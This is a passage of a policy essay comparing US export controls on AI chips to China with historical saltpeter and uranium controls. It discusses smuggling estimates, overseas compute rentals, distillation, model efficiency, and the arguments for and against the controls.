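Smugglers have certainly taken restricted chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, who told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The number of chips is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would fill seven clusters of 20,000 chips, and the low estimate would fill half of one.

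Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the supply chain was too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's chips usually go into other companies' computers, which may sit in boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. When Nvidia checked its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed but says it has found no proof of smuggling. The Justice Department is investigating.

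This exposes a gap in the argument that compute is easy to detect. A working cluster can be detected by its power use, but a boxed server can't. Most smuggling presumably happens before anyone plugs in the chips, when they are about as easy to hide as a sack of saltpeter labeled as salt.

China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 that year. If he was right, the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 may have equaled 70 percent of what Huawei could make in 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese companies have had more than a year since then to expand.

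Chinese developers could also gain access to American chips by renting them. In his opening statement on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

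The Business Times also reports the most specific estimate of how much losing these rentals would slow model releases. The Beijing company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter say it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). Its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027.

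This forecast came from the company through anonymous sources, before any cutoff had happened. Moonshot could also find other chips in the meantime, in China or abroad. Still, the forecast suggests that foreign chips had become important to at least one leading Chinese developer, and that the earlier controls had not stopped it from using them.

Some data centers in Asia were approaching American companies to replace their Chinese customers, according to a headline in The Business Times, an early sign that they expect to lose business. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That would fit a loss of Chinese demand, but one month's change could have many other causes.

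### Efficiency and distillation

Developers who cannot get enough chips can try to use fewer, much as eighteenth-century armies saved powder by boring their cannon more accurately. One way is to build smaller models, which generally take less computing power to train and run. On November 23 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

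American companies can use efficient designs too, so these designs do not necessarily close the gap, but they do reduce the number of chips needed to reach any fixed level of ability. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect compute controls to weaken over time, as better hardware and algorithms let people build the same system with fewer chips.

Another method is distillation, which means training one model on a more capable model's answers. The developer benefits from compute that someone else has already used, which is especially useful to a company with few chips. Chip controls cannot stop distillation as long as the company can get answers from the stronger model.

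OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent distillation. Z.AI had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the American companies' increasingly effective safeguards. The new chip rule is very unlikely to have caused that initial delay, because it took effect only on November 19, but the same person said the rule could push the release into 2027.

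*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the Business Times, lists export controls, the distillation crackdown and China's still-maturing chip industry as threats to Chinese AI development, and gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Because the article lists these threats together, it is hard to say how much of any future delay will come from chips. Some of the lag would remain even if Washington lifted its chip controls, because American companies could still guard their models' answers against distillation.

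### How chips differ from gunpowder

The most important difference is that chips are far harder to make than saltpeter. A planter could follow LeConte's pamphlet and produce saltpeter from stable earth, and France multiplied its output within months in 1794 by appealing to ordinary citizens. No individual could make an AI chip by such simple means. Some experts think that advanced chips could be made without EUV machines, but much less efficiently. The supply is also more concentrated than saltpeter ever was. Even if India produced 70 percent of the world's saltpeter, which is the high estimate, Britain's rivals had other sources, whereas ASML had no competitor in EUV lithography.

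Chips last much longer in use than gunpowder. Washington's army fired off its powder, so a ban on imports began to hurt within weeks of the start of the war. A chip can train one model after another for years, so an embargo leaves a rival with all the chips it has already bought, smuggled or made.

That stock also loses value as leading systems use more compute. If the compute used to train them kept doubling every six months, a cluster large enough to train one today would supply only a quarter of what a similar project needed a year later. Stored gunpowder lost usefulness much more slowly, if at all, when the enemy bought more. Chip controls can thus slow a rival that wants to stay at the frontier, but do much less against one that only wants to match older systems.

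Chips can also be used from a distance. Gunpowder had to reach the person firing it, so customs officers and naval patrols had a chance to intercept it. A developer in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia and bring home only the result, which is why the United States had to extend its controls from shipments to customers. Remote use also gives the United States a power that Britain never had, because a data center can cut off a customer partway through the work, while a gunpowder seller had no control over a keg once it left the warehouse.

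Saltpeter and AI chips both have civilian uses. Saltpeter went into fireworks, medicines and metalworking, and nineteenth-century officials in India relaxed their rules because the rules were hampering the trade. AI chips are a tiny part of the chip market, so restrictions on them need not affect most electronics. But the same AI chips can run a translation service and a military program on the same day, so an inspector learns little about their use by counting them.

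Finally, a trained model can be copied, and chip controls cannot recall one that already exists. Gunpowder was different because every shot used some up, so cutting off the supply would eventually stop the guns from firing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the thousands used to train it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people can use the model without repeating the training.

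Someone who copies a model still needs thousands of chips to serve many users, but many dangerous uses might need only one copy. To prevent those, a government has to act before training is finished or protect the model another way, such as through better security at the company that holds it.

### Uranium and saltpeter as precedents

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, and plants process and enrich it until it can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. Similarly, fabs turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. Both processes are long and expensive, and both can be monitored at several points. Governments track uranium with export licenses, serial numbers and international inspections, and Sastry and colleagues suggest similar records for AI chips. They partly credit the uranium measures with the slow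 spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

Some stages of chip production have only one manufacturer, which makes chips easier to control in this respect than nuclear-related goods. Each of the nuclear-related goods that an international group of supplier countries controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The paper also describes where the comparison fails. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can find it, but chips give off no such signal. A chip is also more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it does the processing and remains afterward. Nuclear controls developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

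The most serious objection is that trained models can be copied. Someone who has a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, whereas someone who has the design of a nuclear weapon still needs uranium or plutonium to build it. Nuclear controls can therefore remain effective even after a good deal of scientific information is published, but publishing one model can undo much of what chip controls had achieved. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to set up controls and protect weights early, though a skeptic could equally take it as a reason to doubt that the nuclear precedent applies.

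People looking for ways to restrain AI have also turned to China's control of saltpeter. According to an answer in one online forum discussion, the Song had a state monopoly over saltpeter, a secret gunpowder recipe and officials who promoted traditional weapons, and under the Ming a "Saltpeter Censorate" ran the monopoly. That office is unconfirmed, and the central Ming offices that historians describe made guns.

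Another participant proposed the modern equivalent, in which governments would track chipmaking tools, inspect every chip factory and keep powerful chips in licensed data centers. A skeptic replied that about 880 years passed between the founding of the Song and the Opium War, and doubted that a ban on advanced AI would last even 20 years before foreign rivals overtook the countries that obeyed it.

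The historical evidence does not support the claim that a ban succeeded for 880 years. The Jin had gunpowder bombs by 1126, and private makers operated under both the Ming and the Qing. The uranium comparison is more useful because those controls existed and had some measurable success.

### Time gained and power concentrated

Supporters can argue that the controls are worthwhile even if China eventually gets around them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may determine when, rather than whether, a country or company gets a certain ability. A delay could allow time to build defenses, such as better computer security, before dangerous abilities spread. Moonshot's forecast of a delay of six months or more gives a rough idea of how long that might be. Because new fabs and lithography machines take years to develop, the delay could last longer than most powder embargoes did.

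The value of that time depends on what people do with it. If developers elsewhere use the extra months only to build more powerful systems, the controls may widen their lead without making anyone safer. Unlike Britain's embargo of 1861, the American controls on China come with no single demand that Beijing could satisfy.

Opponents of the controls can argue that the controls encourage the substitution they are meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. A Chinese chipmaker that once competed with Nvidia on quality now has customers who cannot legally buy Nvidia's best products. Similarly, France and Germany both found ways to replace imported nitrate.

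How quickly a country can replace a lost supply depends on the industry it has when the supply stops, as it did for Germany, which already had an ammonia plant in 1914. China has working fabs and skilled engineers, but it has to replace more than one difficult process, including lithography and advanced memory. A sudden, complete ban on chips would hurt most if it came before Chinese companies could make enough of their own. A long series of partial bans gives them a motive and time to prepare, and American policy since 2022 has looked more like this.

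Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, according to Faisal. Continued sales reduce demand for Chinese substitutes but also supply the compute that the controls are supposed to deny. The Chinese government rejects the controls altogether. Chow quotes an embassy spokesman who said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest.

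Another objection is that the controls concentrate power in the United States and its companies. The November rule lets American-owned data centers in Malaysia or Brazil receive advanced chips without the license that local competitors need. A country that accepts this arrangement may end up renting its compute from a few American companies, a little like the Indian rulers who closed their saltpeter works and relied on a yearly delivery from Calcutta. If Asian data centers replace Chinese customers with American ones, some of the compute denied to China will also go to companies that already have the most.

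Sastry and colleagues list this concentration among the main risks of compute controls. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the thresholds at least once a year, and letting courts and independent inspectors check the regulators. These safeguards would help mostly within a country that adopts them. A foreign government that lost its supply of chips could not rely on an American court to restore it, so that government would still have a reason to make its own chips.
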